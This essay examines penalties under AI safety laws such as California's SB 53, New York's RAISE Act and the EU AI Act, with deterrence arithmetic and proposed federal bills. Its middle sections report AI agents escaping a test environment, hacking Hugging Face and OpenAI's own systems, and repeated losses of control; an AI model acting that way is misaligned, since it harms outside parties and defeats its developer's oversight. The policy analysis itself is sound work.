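A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for companies with higher revenue. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

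The largest developers could afford larger penalties. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, and about half of it involved Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

A New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would penalize developers for each day of a violation. PYMNTS reports a maximum of $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million. The table compares this proposal with the existing laws for companies of different sizes.

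| Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue | Share of $100 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | 0.2% | 0.005% | 0.001% |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | 0.6% | 0.015% | 0.003% |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed), first violation lasting 30 days | 6% | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed), repeat violation lasting 30 days | 18% | 0.45% | 0.09% |
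| EU AI Act | About 3% | 3% | 3% |

The daily fine would be harsh for a company near the threshold and mild for the largest ones. The EU's maximum is about 11 days of revenue for any company above the threshold. The state limits apply to each violation, so an attorney general could seek more by counting several, but matching the EU's maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue would take 600 violations under SB 53.

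A developer deciding whether to comply will compare the expected fine with what it gains by breaking the rule, not with its total revenue. Suppose its safety plan requires a test that would delay a release by six weeks; Anthropic announced a delay of at least that length in November. If the developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and the delay reduces its sales by just 1% over those six weeks, it loses $23 million. A $1 million fine would not persuade it to wait, even if the fine were certain to be imposed.

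If a company skipped the test and the violation lasted six weeks, the daily fines in RAISE Act 2.0 would total $42 million. That would be enough to deter it if the state had at least a 55% chance of catching it. The EU's maximum of $600 million would be enough even with a 4% chance. These are maximum fines, and an actual fine would probably be lower. SB 53, for instance, ties the amount to how severe the violation was.

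An expected fine of a few hundred thousand dollars could easily exceed the cost of a simple duty, such as the staff time needed to post a report that already exists. SB 53's maximum fine may therefore be large enough to get developers to publish documents on time, but far too small to make them keep an expensive promise in one of those documents.

### Fines for breaking your own plan

None of the three state laws requires a developer to spend a particular amount on safety or keep risk below a particular level. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects that a large developer's plan must cover, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and secures its models. The developer decides what to promise on each subject and can change the plan later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

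Fining developers for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise little. Suppose two companies release similar models without outside testing. If the first had promised testing and the second had promised only to consider it, the first could owe $1 million and the second nothing. A higher fine would give developers even more reason to write vague plans, unless the state also set a minimum that every plan had to meet.

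Publication has some value even without such a minimum, because customers, journalists and employees can compare the plans, and a developer with a strong one may find it easier to recruit safety researchers. The European rules come closer to a safety standard because they require providers to reduce systemic risks, although someone still has to decide how much reduction is enough.

The first known dispute under SB 53 was about whether a developer had followed its own plan. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", and the group said the company had released it without the safeguards its plan required at that level. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog allegation it violated California’s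 new AI law* (2026). The company argued that this model didn't need the safeguards, according to AllMind's *OpenAI appears to have violated California’s AI safety law*.

The Midas Project replied that if the plan was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of developers. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing state law, but no fine has been publicly reported in the dispute. To impose one, the state would have to persuade a court that its reading of OpenAI's plan was better than OpenAI's.

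### The incident that SB 53 missed

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

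The California Legislature's analysis shows that amendments narrowed the bill so that some types of incident count only if they cause actual harm, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York made a similar cut to the maximum fines in its RAISE Act, which were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

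Leaving out incidents without serious harm means the state hears about fewer near misses. The EU's law may also have a gap here, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission might not be able to fine a developer for an intrusion during testing.

OpenAI might still have breached its own plan. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune that the model seemed to have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's framework, at which the company must have certain safeguards before continuing development. If OpenAI did breach its plan, SB 53 would allow a fine of up to $1 million per violation, even though the hack was not a reportable incident.

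In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed before the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By early October, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two more bills on AI safeguards (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

### Lawsuits and orders to stop

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack in November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in an environment they could escape, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

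Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. This is far below SB 53's maximum, but the total depends on what counts as a violation. Bonta says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the penalty would be around $200,000. If the court instead counted each user OpenAI had misled about its safeguards, and there were a million of them, the penalty could reach $2.5 billion.

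California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices the state calls risky, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. Taking away the profit removes the reason to break the rule, and nobody has to estimate the harm to outsiders. But the court would have to work out how much profit came from careless testing, and an unreleased experimental model may not have earned anything yet.

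Court orders could matter more than either payment. Bonta wants the court to require better monitoring and secure testing environments. Florida's Attorney General has gone further and sought a temporary order to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

An order that delays a release costs the developer more when the model is more valuable, so unlike a fixed fine, the penalty rises with the value of winning a race between developers. If a new model would add 10% to the revenue of a company earning $20 billion a year, a six-week halt would cost it $230 million in revenue. But a halt deprives users of the model and can help a more careless rival win. The developer may also carry on as before until a judge rules.

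OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Other developers also have reason to worry. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories, and that attorneys general from 15 states have asked OpenAI about the hack.

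Before California sued, OpenAI had promised stricter controls on its agents, more isolated test environments and significantly more spending on oversight. No SB 53 fine prompted those promises. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits probably influenced OpenAI, but it also had practical reasons to act, since Bonta says its agents had also broken into the company's own critical systems.

The threat of a lawsuit can also make a developer less willing to report an incident. If a report is likely to lead to a case worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a $1 million fine for staying silent gives it little reason to come forward. Hugging Face discovered the July attack itself, but a victim with weaker security might never notice one. California's whistleblower rules make staying silent riskier, because a developer can't count on its staff to keep quiet.

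### Stronger penalties under discussion

RAISE Act 2.0 would raise the fines and cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, even one with little revenue. It would also require developers to have yearly outside safety audits and a senior officer to certify their filings.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on the main ideas for a bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals, each of which would set up a new regulator with the power to block dangerous models:

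| Proposal | How it would control frontier models |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need a licence before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies, and models must meet official safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders. This is the closest of these measures to a charge for external harm, and it would fit the Hugging Face case well. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the government could order emergency halts almost immediately.

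None of the three would override stronger state laws. An earlier draft from June would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That could have left developers facing fewer penalties than before.

Anthropic has written its own bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could stop a model only by asking a federal judge, and only if the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also override some state rules on reporting and outside evaluation. The high threshold would protect developers from unjustified halts but give the government little power over repeated smaller incidents.

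Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed much harsher penalties. Their bills would pause development of models above a computing threshold until a federal review process was in place, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The threat of prison could deter executives even when a fine would be too small to have much effect on their company.

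Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump opposes measures that might slow the AI industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports enough support in both parties for some legislation, but describes its scope and timing as uncertain.

### Public money for safety work

Governments subsidize developers' safety work much less than the theory of corrective subsidies would suggest. SB 53 provides for a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support safe and ethical AI research. That part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it, and it doesn't pay developers for their own safety work. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million, mainly to fund researchers outside the large companies.

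New York will charge AI developers fees to fund the office that oversees them, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The general US research tax credit covers safety work but doesn't favour it over other research.

### Are small fines a sensible start?

In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends the three states' approach. He argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than lawmakers can write detailed rules. Modest fines suit this approach in some ways. Nobody yet knows how courts will interpret terms such as "materially increased catastrophic risk", so a developer could break the law in good faith. The states can also use the first few years of reports to find out what developers do before deciding what to require.

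Small fines can work when regulators impose them, as the case of the American paper mills shows. California's main problem may therefore be that it has no known fines so far, rather than that its maximum is too low.

There is a good case for small fines when reports are late or documents are missing, but a poor one when a developer must complete costly safeguards before release. New York and Illinois triple their maximum fine for repeat violations, while the US Environmental Protection Agency fines its worst offenders about 13 times as much as ordinary ones. In the example of the six-week delay, even a $3 million fine would cost the company less than waiting another six days.
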